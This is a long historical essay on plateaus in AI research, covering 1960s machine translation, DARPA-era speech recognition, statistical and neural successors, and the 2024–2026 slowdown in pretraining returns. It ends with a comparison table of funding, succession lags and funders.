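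Most of this funding soon disappeared. Hutchins names two projects that continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Their last NSF grants before the report totaled about $412,000, roughly a fifth of the government's average annual spending on the whole field. But as with Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons, part of the decline came before the publication that people blame for it. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended by 1964. Air Force spending, which had always varied a lot, fell from $2 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in 1965.

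Pierce wanted to redirect language research, not end it. He asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers), more than the government had been spending on translation. But the result for machine translation was a long lull. Winfred Lehmann recalls in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the NSF paid no further attention to the subject until 1985. The field also lost people and knowledge, which was just as serious. Jonathan Slocum writes in *Later Years* that when he took over the Texas project in 1979, after it had found new funding, he was well trained in language processing but knew "virtually nothing" about machine translation.

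It is less clear that the cuts delayed better translation. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, called ALPAC unfair because scientists at two laboratories with working systems preferred machine translation when given the choice. Yet he considered the cut timely, because the existing programmes had done most of what was then possible. The stronger criticism is that the committee considered only Russian texts for American officials and scientists. Hutchins points out that it overlooked the needs of international business, which might have paid for research when the government stopped.

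### A speech programme without an agreed test

Pierce was equally doubtful about speech recognition. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, the head of DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of another committee that Pierce chaired. Roberts wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a limited subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. According to the National Research Council, DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund a second five-year project.

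The best result came from Harpy, a program at Carnegie Mellon University. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, answered requests for documents from both men and women, and misunderstood about 5 per cent of the requests. A rival program from the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman understood about half of its test sentences. But Harpy had fewer words to choose from at each point in a sentence, because its grammar allowed a much narrower range of sentences than its rival's. DARPA and the researchers had not settled such details of the test in advance, so they disagreed about whether Harpy had met the target.

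DARPA cancelled the follow-on project during the wider tightening of its AI funding in the 1970s, so the disputed test may not have been the only reason. J. C. R. Licklider, a former head of the computing office, later said the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced an impressive enough device. DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, as part of Strategic Computing.

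### IBM and hidden Markov models

The successor had already appeared inside the cancelled programme in Dragon, a speech recogniser built by James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon relied on a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that mathematicians at a defence research institute had developed in the 1960s. It contained no rules of grammar or knowledge of the subject. *The Harpy speech recognition system* describes how Harpy combined design choices from Dragon and an earlier, knowledge-based program but left out Dragon's probabilities for moving from one state to the next.

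A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as words, which produce the sounds that a microphone records. It needs to know how likely each word is to follow the previous one, and how likely each word is to produce a given sound. Suppose a noisy recording contains two words. The first sounds more like "bread" than "red", and the second sounds more like "vine" than "wine". The program multiplies the probabilities for each combination:

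| Words | First sound, given first word | Second word, given first word | Second sound, given second word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red wine | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0024 |
| red vine | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| bread wine | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.00018 |
| bread vine | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00003 |

If "red" and "bread" are equally common as first words, "red wine" has a probability of 89 per cent, even though each sound on its own fits another word better. The program needs only a count of how often "wine" follows "red" in a large amount of text, and no information about what wine is.

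The method also avoids having to score every possible sentence. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sentences. But in this model the probability of a word depends only on the word before it, so at each step the program can keep only the best sequence ending in each of the 1,000 words. Extending those sequences by one word takes a million calculations, and completing the ten-word sentence takes about nine million. Real systems divided words into short pieces of sound and often considered the two previous words, but they used the same principle.

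Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked with him on Dragon, joined IBM in 1975. Frederick Jelinek's group there was already using statistics to recognise speech. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that IBM hoped speech recognition would create demand for its mainframes, which were losing customers to smaller computers. The group needed enormous amounts of text to count word sequences. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed into computers while defending itself against an antitrust case.

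IBM continued its speech research even though its programs were slow. The Bakers' program for a 1,000-word vocabulary took about an hour to decode one sentence. By 1984 the IBM group could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but each sentence still took a mainframe all night. Other companies gave up sooner. The Bakers left IBM in 1979 for a speech company owned by the oil company Exxon, which abandoned the business within three years. They then founded Dragon Systems, which survived partly on government contracts. In 1997 it released a program that could take continuous dictation on ordinary personal computers, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

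### From speech back to translation

In the late 1980s IBM's researchers applied the same approach to translation. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e),

where P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English, and P(f | e) is the probability that f is its French translation. For *vin rouge*, the second factor might be about the same for "red wine" and "wine red", because both contain the right words. The first factor strongly favours "red wine". IBM learned the translation probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

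Machine translation had already begun to revive by then. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, describes new rule-based systems in the 1980s, so research picked up again before anything replaced the rule-based approach. According to Haigh, statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language processing by about 1992. That was 26 years after the ALPAC report and eight years after DARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech.

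Speech recognition fared better than machine translation because it had private funding. As Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, translation researchers depended on a few government agencies, which left them vulnerable when those agencies lost confidence. Speech recognition also lost its main government funder, but IBM could pay for a small group out of its profits and did not have to show DARPA a working device by 1976.

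### Conversational speech in the 2000s

Statistical systems improved steadily on clear speech. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the best system got 13.5 per cent of words wrong on recordings of American news broadcasts, compared with 16.2 per cent a year earlier. Telephone conversations were much harder, because people hesitate, interrupt themselves and pronounce words carelessly. When DARPA began its EARS programme in 2002, the error rate on them was 25 to 30 per cent, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. DARPA wanted to cut that rate by a factor of five within five years.

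In a 2010 essay, summarised in Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* (2010), the writer Robert Fortner declared that progress in speech recognition had stopped unnoticed after accuracy reached 80 per cent in 2001. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeats the claim and adds that more data and computing power had made no difference. An industry reply, Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, objected that a technology can be useful without matching people.

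Fortner exaggerated the plateau. On a set of telephone conversations from 2003, the best system of that year had an error rate of 20.4 per cent. A year later IBM reached 16.1 per cent on the same recordings, using better methods and about ten times as much training data. The extra data helped, but even combined with better methods it removed only about a fifth of the errors, and at that rate DARPA's target was far away.

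By the end of the 2000s, researchers were looking for new approaches. In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009), a working group set out to find neglected ideas that could bring "major paradigm shifts".

Funding continued, according to Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead*, although Fortner said it had stopped. In 2005, DARPA replaced EARS with a programme that combined transcription and translation. *Babel Overview* (2011), from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes the agency's new project, which tested researchers every year on a language they had not prepared for. Meanwhile, companies were putting speech recognition into telephone services and then smartphones.

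### Neural networks replace one part of the speech recogniser

A speech recogniser of the 2000s used a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves, to calculate how well each short slice of sound fitted each state of a hidden Markov model. Researchers replaced only the mixture with a deep neural network, and could leave the hidden Markov model, the pronunciation dictionary and the word probabilities unchanged.

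Researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM compared the two kinds of system on their own data. Three of the results show how the advantage grew when the method moved from a small research test to larger collections:

| Year | Group | Material | Error with older method (%) | Error with neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Toronto | Individual sounds in read sentences | 24.4 | 23.0 |
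| 2011 | Microsoft | Telephone conversations | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| 2012 | Google | Spoken searches and dictation | 16.0 | 12.3 |

The Microsoft result was the most important. A network trained on about 300 hours of conversations matched the older method trained on around 2,000 hours. A Microsoft research executive called the advance "the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979", according to the encyclopaedia article *Speech Recognition*.

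Microsoft was using neural networks to search the speech in audio and video files by June 2012, and Google put them into voice search on Android phones that summer. These uses came three years after the Toronto result and about one year after Microsoft's. Both companies had adopted the method before the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest that autumn.

DARPA's goal for EARS implied an error rate of 5 to 6 per cent by about 2007. Microsoft reached 5.8 per cent on a well-known set of telephone conversations in 2016, and *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) compares this with the performance of professional transcribers. IBM soon tested human transcribers again and found that they made fewer errors than Microsoft had reported. Even so, the machine error rate on these recordings had fallen from about 14 per cent in a few years.

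### Neural translation

By the early 2010s, most machine translation systems were phrase-based. They divided a sentence into short phrases, looked up translations they had learned from existing documents, and used word probabilities to choose and order them. They worked poorly when a choice depended on a distant part of the sentence, as can happen in German, where part of the verb often comes at the end.

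Progress in phrase-based translation had slowed. Researchers usually measured it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human versions. On one fixed English-to-German test, the University of Edinburgh's phrase-based systems improved from about 20 in 2013 to only 21.5 in 2016. The university's neural system scored nearly 25 in 2016.

Neural translation had become competitive only two years earlier. In September 2014 Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the Toronto vision network, and two colleagues at Google trained one network to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and another to write the French translation from it. Their system scored 34.8 on an English-to-French test, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system, but the best system in that year's contest scored 37.0. Neural translation pulled ahead in the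 contests in 2016, when Edinburgh's neural systems came first or tied for first among comparable entries in seven of the eight language directions they entered. Interpro's *How AI Translation Began with Machine Translation Technology in the 1970s* dates the change to around 2014, which is too early for the contests.

Google began using a neural system for Chinese-to-English translation in September 2016, two years after Sutskever's paper. In Google's own comparisons, people found an average of 60 per cent fewer errors in the neural translations than in the phrase-based ones, although the test used simple, isolated sentences. In November Google expanded the service to eight language pairs in total, and Microsoft also introduced neural translation. Facebook finished switching to neural translation in August 2017.

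Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, also came from translation research. A group in Montreal introduced it in 2014 so that a network could draw on the relevant words of the original sentence instead of compressing the sentence into one list of numbers. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, where it beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two BLEU points.

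### Why the later change was faster

The biggest difference between the two plateaus was probably data. In 1966 nobody had large collections of translated documents that a computer could use, and Jelinek's group later had to search for machine-readable text. By 2011 statistical researchers had spent more than 20 years collecting recordings and translations, and neural networks could learn from the same material. Investment in statistical methods had therefore funded much of what neural networks needed, while the video game market had funded the development of GPUs.

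Shared tests made it easy to recognise the better method. After the dispute over Harpy, DARPA's managers and researchers agreed on test rules in advance, and the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, ran evaluations every year. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists broadcasts, telephone conversations and meetings among the material for 2002. Mark Liberman's *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016) dates this "common task" method to about 1986 and credits it with three decades of steady progress. He makes a similar case in the AAAI's magazine with Charles Wayne, who managed several of the DARPA programmes. Wayne was judging his own work, but their case is supported by the contrast between 1976, when nobody could say whether Harpy had succeeded, and 2011, when any speech researcher could see what a drop in error rate from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent meant.

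Companies also already had products they could improve. Google could install a better recogniser on its servers and improve voice search for every user. In the 1970s, IBM had only a program that took an hour to decode a sentence, so even a large improvement would have earned it nothing for years.

In speech recognition, engineers could replace a single component with a neural network and keep the rest of a working system. This helped but was not essential, because neural translation replaced nearly the whole phrase-based system and still went from a promising paper to Google's service in only two years. The new translation system took the same input and produced the same output, so users did not have to change anything.

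The speed of the later change depends on the starting point. The succession lag was about three years if researchers recognised the speech plateau in 2009, but 11 years if the plateau began in 2001, as Fortner thought. Researchers had already tried combining neural networks with hidden Markov models around 1990, using networks with a single hidden layer, but the computers of the time could not train deeper ones on large collections of speech. Counting from then, the new method took more than 20 years to become dominant, about as long as statistical translation did after ALPAC. The important difference is that speech researchers had jobs, grants and a method that was still improving throughout that time.

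### Whether the tests narrowed research

DARPA's evaluations spread good ideas because every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, but the National Research Council warned in 1999 that this may also have reduced the variety of approaches. A field in which everyone improves the same method may have no successor ready when progress on that method slows.

Some evidence supports the warning. Hidden Markov models dominated speech recognition for about 25 years, and the 2009 working group was looking for directions that researchers had neglected. New methods also tend to score worse at first. In 2015, a neural system from Montreal scored about two BLEU points below Edinburgh's phrase-based one on the English-to-German test, and a funder who looked only at that year's scores would have backed the wrong method. The organisers of a 2015 contest at EMNLP, a language-processing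 conference, gave every entrant a starting system about as good as the previous year's best. This helped newcomers but also encouraged them to make small changes to the existing approach.

The tests did not keep neural networks out, however. The Toronto group proved its method on a collection of recordings that DARPA had commissioned in the 1980s, although the group was not part of an established speech laboratory. A group with an unfashionable idea could now persuade the field with a single test score, a chance that Rosenblatt's followers and the early statistical researchers never had. Computers were also not powerful enough for deep networks during much of those 25 years, so more varied research would not necessarily have produced them much sooner.

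Shared tests probably discouraged some researchers from looking for a successor to the dominant method but led others to accept one much sooner. The search depended on funding that was not tied to test scores, such as CIFAR's support for Hinton's group in Toronto and IBM's support for Jelinek's group.

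## Slowing returns from larger pretraining runs, 2024 to 2026

After the transformer appeared in 2017, developers found that making language models larger reliably improved them. Late in 2024, people inside the leading companies began to say that this was producing smaller gains than before. Within months, the companies moved effort to a later stage of training, and total spending kept rising. In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again, at least at OpenAI.

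### What scaling laws predict

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that testers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of one) that actually came next, then average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39, and at one in two the loss would be 0.69.

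In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law in computing power, in the amount of data and in the number of weights. The programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots. For computing power C, the law is

L = aC^(−α),

and they put α at about 0.05. Ten times as much computing power then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. For a model that starts with a loss of 2, the steps look like this:

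| Computing bill | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.00 | |
| $100 million | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| $1 billion | 1.59 | 0.19 |
| $10 billion | 1.42 | 0.17 |

The last step costs 100 times as much as the first but lowers the loss by about four-fifths as much. Under the scaling law, returns per dollar therefore fall at every scale, but this became a practical problem only when the next step cost billions. Loss also can't fall to zero, because some text is impossible to predict, but nobody knows how low it can go.

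Better methods can reduce the cost of training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of each year's public datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better models as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, they equal a 44-fold increase, which would cut the loss in the table by 17 per cent for the same money. But the largest run used only 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, millions of times fewer than a leading commercial model, so the split between data and models may be different at full scale.

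### The disappointing models of 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported similar results for new models at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because computing power was growing but there was only one internet to learn from. He later dated the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and said it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

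The press accounts relied on unnamed employees, and Sutskever had just founded a company that needed investors to believe in new research. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published two years later are better evidence. A Chinese technology outlet gives several of them in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

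| Model | Release | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so the larger run clearly improved the model. GPT-4.5 still disappointed, partly because o1 had already scored higher without better pretraining.

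### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. The main addition in o1 was much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers had used the technique before, but mostly with people judging the answers. In the newer form, the model practises on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

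In one common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Suppose it makes eight and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. So pretraining must produce a model that can solve the problem occasionally.

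Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If an answer takes 500 tokens and the reasoning takes another 9,500, the model produces 20 times as much text as it would by answering directly. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, this reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, and the company can charge customers for it. Customers therefore began to pay part of the cost of better performance that research budgets had covered.

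Reinforcement learning was also cheap to expand at first. A company that spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning can do ten times as much reinforcement learning for an extra $9 million, while ten times as much pretraining would cost an extra $900 million. This advantage disappears once the two stages cost the same.

According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in its use of computing power for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5, both released in the summer of 2025. If the extra growth stopped there, also according to the discussion, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The best score on the standard Epoch index still rose by about 14 points between March 2025 and March 2026.

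Rivals copied the approach within six months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, and Google released one in December. DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, and Anthropic added extended reasoning to Claude in February. By comparison, speech researchers had needed about three years to take deep networks from the first good results to products. Every model that set a record on the index from March 2025 to March 2026 was a reasoning model, according to the research group Epoch AI.

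Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. The change came five months before the o1 preview, so reasoning models may not explain all of it, although the scores are too noisy to date it precisely. Developers also began using more computing power at answer time in the same period, which makes the causes hard to separate. One of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no speedup. It tests models on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning had not targeted.

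The timing also differed between companies. A late-2026 comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning later, whereas others credit AI coding agents with speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was also using far better coding agents by then, so the timing alone cannot show which explanation is right.

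### The loss figures of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI code kept out of their training. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt a shared measure for safety standards, and thought this goal justified giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

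In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The second rate depends on a few models released within nine months, and 机器之心, a Chinese technology news outlet, gives METR's range for the increase as roughly 4 to 10 times. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. GPT-4o typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the unreleased model.

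Loss had changed very little before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

Some of this flat stretch may be a measurement error. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens for GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If a model's loss is 0.3 per character, its loss per token is 0.9 with three-character tokens and 1.2 with four-character ones, though it predicts the text equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the figures understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokens would not explain why loss then barely moved until GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's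 shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another pseudonymous LessWrong writer offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI fell behind because it failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, the company solved its problems around March 2026 and caught up by applying two years of accumulated research and using computing power that had become available in the meantime.

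The size of the improvement fits this account. With α at 0.05, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's takes about 31 times as much effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. That is about fourfold growth a year over two and a half years, roughly the rate at which developers had long been expanding their largest training runs. This is only a rough check, because Kaplan and his colleagues estimated the exponent on ordinary text, and code may behave differently.

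Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the scaling laws, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic used different test text, so only the rates of change can be compared with other loss curves. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. Its best released model has since reached 0.237, and an unreleased one reached 0.225 in November. Even measured to the unreleased model, loss has fallen only about twice as fast since April as it did before, though 机器之心 describes the curve as turning steeply downwards in 2026.

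Anthropic's curve declines more steadily than OpenAI's, which suggests that much of OpenAI's long stall was specific to OpenAI. If pretraining in general had reached a limit in 2024 and overcome it in 2026, Anthropic's curve should bend about as sharply as OpenAI's.

### Whether pretraining ever plateaued

Raschka argues that pretraining never plateaued but was "boring" while most attention went to reinforcement learning. He would still like to see the losses of OpenAI's models plotted against the computing power used to train them. A chart of losses by date doesn't show whether a company gained little from a large increase in computing power or barely increased it.

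Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan said that better methods had become more important than the size of a run, though the company still needed enormous computing power for experiments, reinforcement learning and artificial training data. Much of the recent improvement therefore came from research on how to pretrain, which makes it weaker evidence of what a company would gain by making the same kind of run ten times larger.

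Progress outside pretraining has also been large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the record for open-weight models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. By this estimate, about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

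The narrow complaint of 2024, that OpenAI was getting too little from larger runs to justify their cost given its other uses for the money, holds up fairly well. But GPT-4.5 may have performed just as the scaling law predicted. Outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used. Capability scores rose faster after 2024 than before, so transformer-based AI as a whole did not plateau.

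A future levelling-off may be harder to interpret, because loss could stop falling if companies choose to wait. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Companies could also make a model's measured loss look worse than its capabilities would suggest. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

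### Who pays

The estimate of $252 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024 mainly covers acquisitions and stakes in companies, and excludes most spending on data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Much of this is for AI, but the data centres serve customers as well as researchers, so the totals greatly overstate research investment.

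These four companies can pay for most of it from established businesses such as advertising, online shopping and software. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors and, increasingly, on customers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in 2026 that Anthropic was strongly rumoured to be close to its first profitable quarter, and that companies were surprised by how much their employees' use of language models cost.

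Earlier evidence of demand was more mixed. Senator reports that 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one purpose, but cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Willison sees November 2025 as a turning point, when new models made coding agents noticeably more useful. His account is less formal than a survey, but it covers a later period, when companies were paying for regular use.

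### How researchers moved in

Many researchers had moved into language models before anyone reported a slowdown. Senator counted one AAAI paper with large language models in its title in 2022 and 264 in 2025. Papers for the 2025 conference were due in August 2024, a month before the o1 preview. The count therefore reflects the rush after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and cannot show how researchers reacted to disappointing pretraining runs.

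AAAI accepted about 3,000 papers in 2025, and fewer than one in ten named language models, the dominant technology, in its title. Applied work followed a little later. In 2025, four of the nine papers on systems already in use at AAAI's companion conference on applied AI named language models in their titles, the first there to do so.

### Money for other approaches

Investors did not wait for a plateau before they funded alternatives. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes five start-ups that raised about $3.3 billion between them:

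| Company | Leading figure | Money raised | Technical bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | More than $1 billion | Predicting abstract descriptions of the world |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | More than $1 billion | Reinforcement learning without human data |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | $1 billion | Generating interactive worlds |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | $310 million | General-purpose world models |
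| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | $13.5 million | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning |

The total is little more than 1 per cent of corporate AI investment in 2024. It is also about 100 times what DARPA approved for its neural network programme in the late 1980s, before adjusting for inflation.

LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, does not think larger language models will reach human-level AI. His design, JEPA, is meant to avoid predicting every detail. A program that predicts the next frame of a street video pixel by pixel has to guess how each leaf will move. JEPA first compresses the scene into a more abstract description, then predicts how that description will change. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version of this design, enabled a robot to move objects it had never seen. AMI Labs wants to extend the idea to planning, so that a system can predict the results of its actions before choosing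 one.

The evidence on LeCun's argument is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. In a later experiment, transformers learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but their internal maps contained impossible routes. These results show that a model can learn about a world by predicting text, but can also predict well without an accurate picture of that world.

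Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, where his AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat a leading chess program. He now wants systems to learn from experience without first imitating human writing. But most situations outside games lack the exact rules and clear winner that chess has. A system that hasn't first learned from human writing would also lack the partial competence that makes today's reinforcement learning work so well.

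World models are already useful for training self-driving cars, but general-purpose ones are at an early stage. Cameron compares them to GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019. They need much more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, and start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

Cao argues that language models can recombine what they know but cannot form truly new concepts, and he wants to add a symbolic system that can. His company's early demonstration is a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, which it says its platform designed. When journalists at Transformer gave Claude the same task, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the platform can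 do something language models cannot.

The large developers are paying for alternatives too. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are working on world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new designs. Investment in alternatives may become hard to measure. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. The technical boundary is also unclear, since V-JEPA 2 uses transformers. If LeCun's approach succeeded, it could replace language models but still use transformers.

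## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Across the eight cases, research investment fell for years after some plateaus but kept growing after others, where a successor took over within three or four years. The table splits symbolic AI by country and the language technologies by subject and period because outcomes differed within each. A question mark means the evidence is thin or another reader could reasonably fill in the cell differently.

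| Case | Plateau recognised | Total research investment | Succession lag | Working successor at the time | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | 1962–66 | Fell for neural networks, grew for AI (?) | 0–4 years | Yes, symbolic AI | US Navy and Army |
| Symbolic AI, Britain | 1972–73 | Fell | About 10 years (?) | Partly | Science Research Council |
| Symbolic AI, United States | 1972 or later (?) | Roughly level in dollars (?) | 5–10 years | Partly, early expert systems | Mostly DARPA |
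| Expert systems, United States | 1987 (?) | Fell | 8 years to probabilistic methods, about 25 to deep learning | Partly (?) | Companies, DARPA |
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1992 (?) | Roughly level (?) | Near 0 for the ministry's money | No | Japan's industry ministry (MITI) |
| Dennard scaling | 2004 | Rose | 14 years to specialised chips (?) | Multicore yes, GPUs partly | Chipmakers |
| Hand-designed features in vision | 2010–13 (?) | Rose (?) | 0–4 years | Yes, from 2012 | Public funders (?), then technology companies |
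| Machine translation, 1960s | 1966 | Fell | About 26 years | No | Three US agencies |
| Speech recognition, 1970s | 1976 | Fell (?) | About 10 years (?) | Yes, but very slow | DARPA, IBM |
| Speech and translation, 2010s | 2009 for speech, unclear for translation (?) | Held or rose (?) | About 3 years for speech | Yes | Companies, US agencies |
| Larger pretraining runs | 2024 (?) | Rose | Under 1 year (?) | Yes, reinforcement learning | Technology companies, investors |

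The entry for investment in vision is based mainly on private funding. AI Impacts cites figures from the data company CB Insights, in which funding for AI start-ups grew more than eightfold between 2012 and 2016, to $5 billion. The figures cover all of AI, including companies that only applied existing methods, and AI Impacts did not check them. For Japan, the encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* states both that MITI stopped funding large computer research projects and that it began a neural network project with similar funding. That project's planned budget supports the second statement. The lag for pretraining is uncertain because reinforcement learning supplemented pretraining rather than replacing it.

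### How the date changes a row

The row for expert systems depends heavily on its starting date, because each possible date marks a different stage of the same decline. Drew McDermott warned of trouble in 1984. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopaedia article, lists the collapse of the Lisp machine market in 1987, the end of new AI spending under Strategic Computing in 1988, and the low point of expert systems' slow decline in 1993. It describes a winter as a chain reaction in which researchers lose confidence first, then the press, then funders.

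Probabilistic methods had become the leading approach in AI research by about 1995. The lag before they took over is 11 years if counted from 1984, eight from 1987 and two from 1993. The wait for deep learning varies less in proportion, from about 28 years if counted from 1984 to about 19 from 1993.

Investment can appear to rise or fall depending on which years and budgets are counted. Federal AI spending, including Strategic Computing, more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, so the four years after McDermott's warning look like a boom. But DARPA's computing office cut its spending on AI and robotics by about a third between 1987 and 1989.

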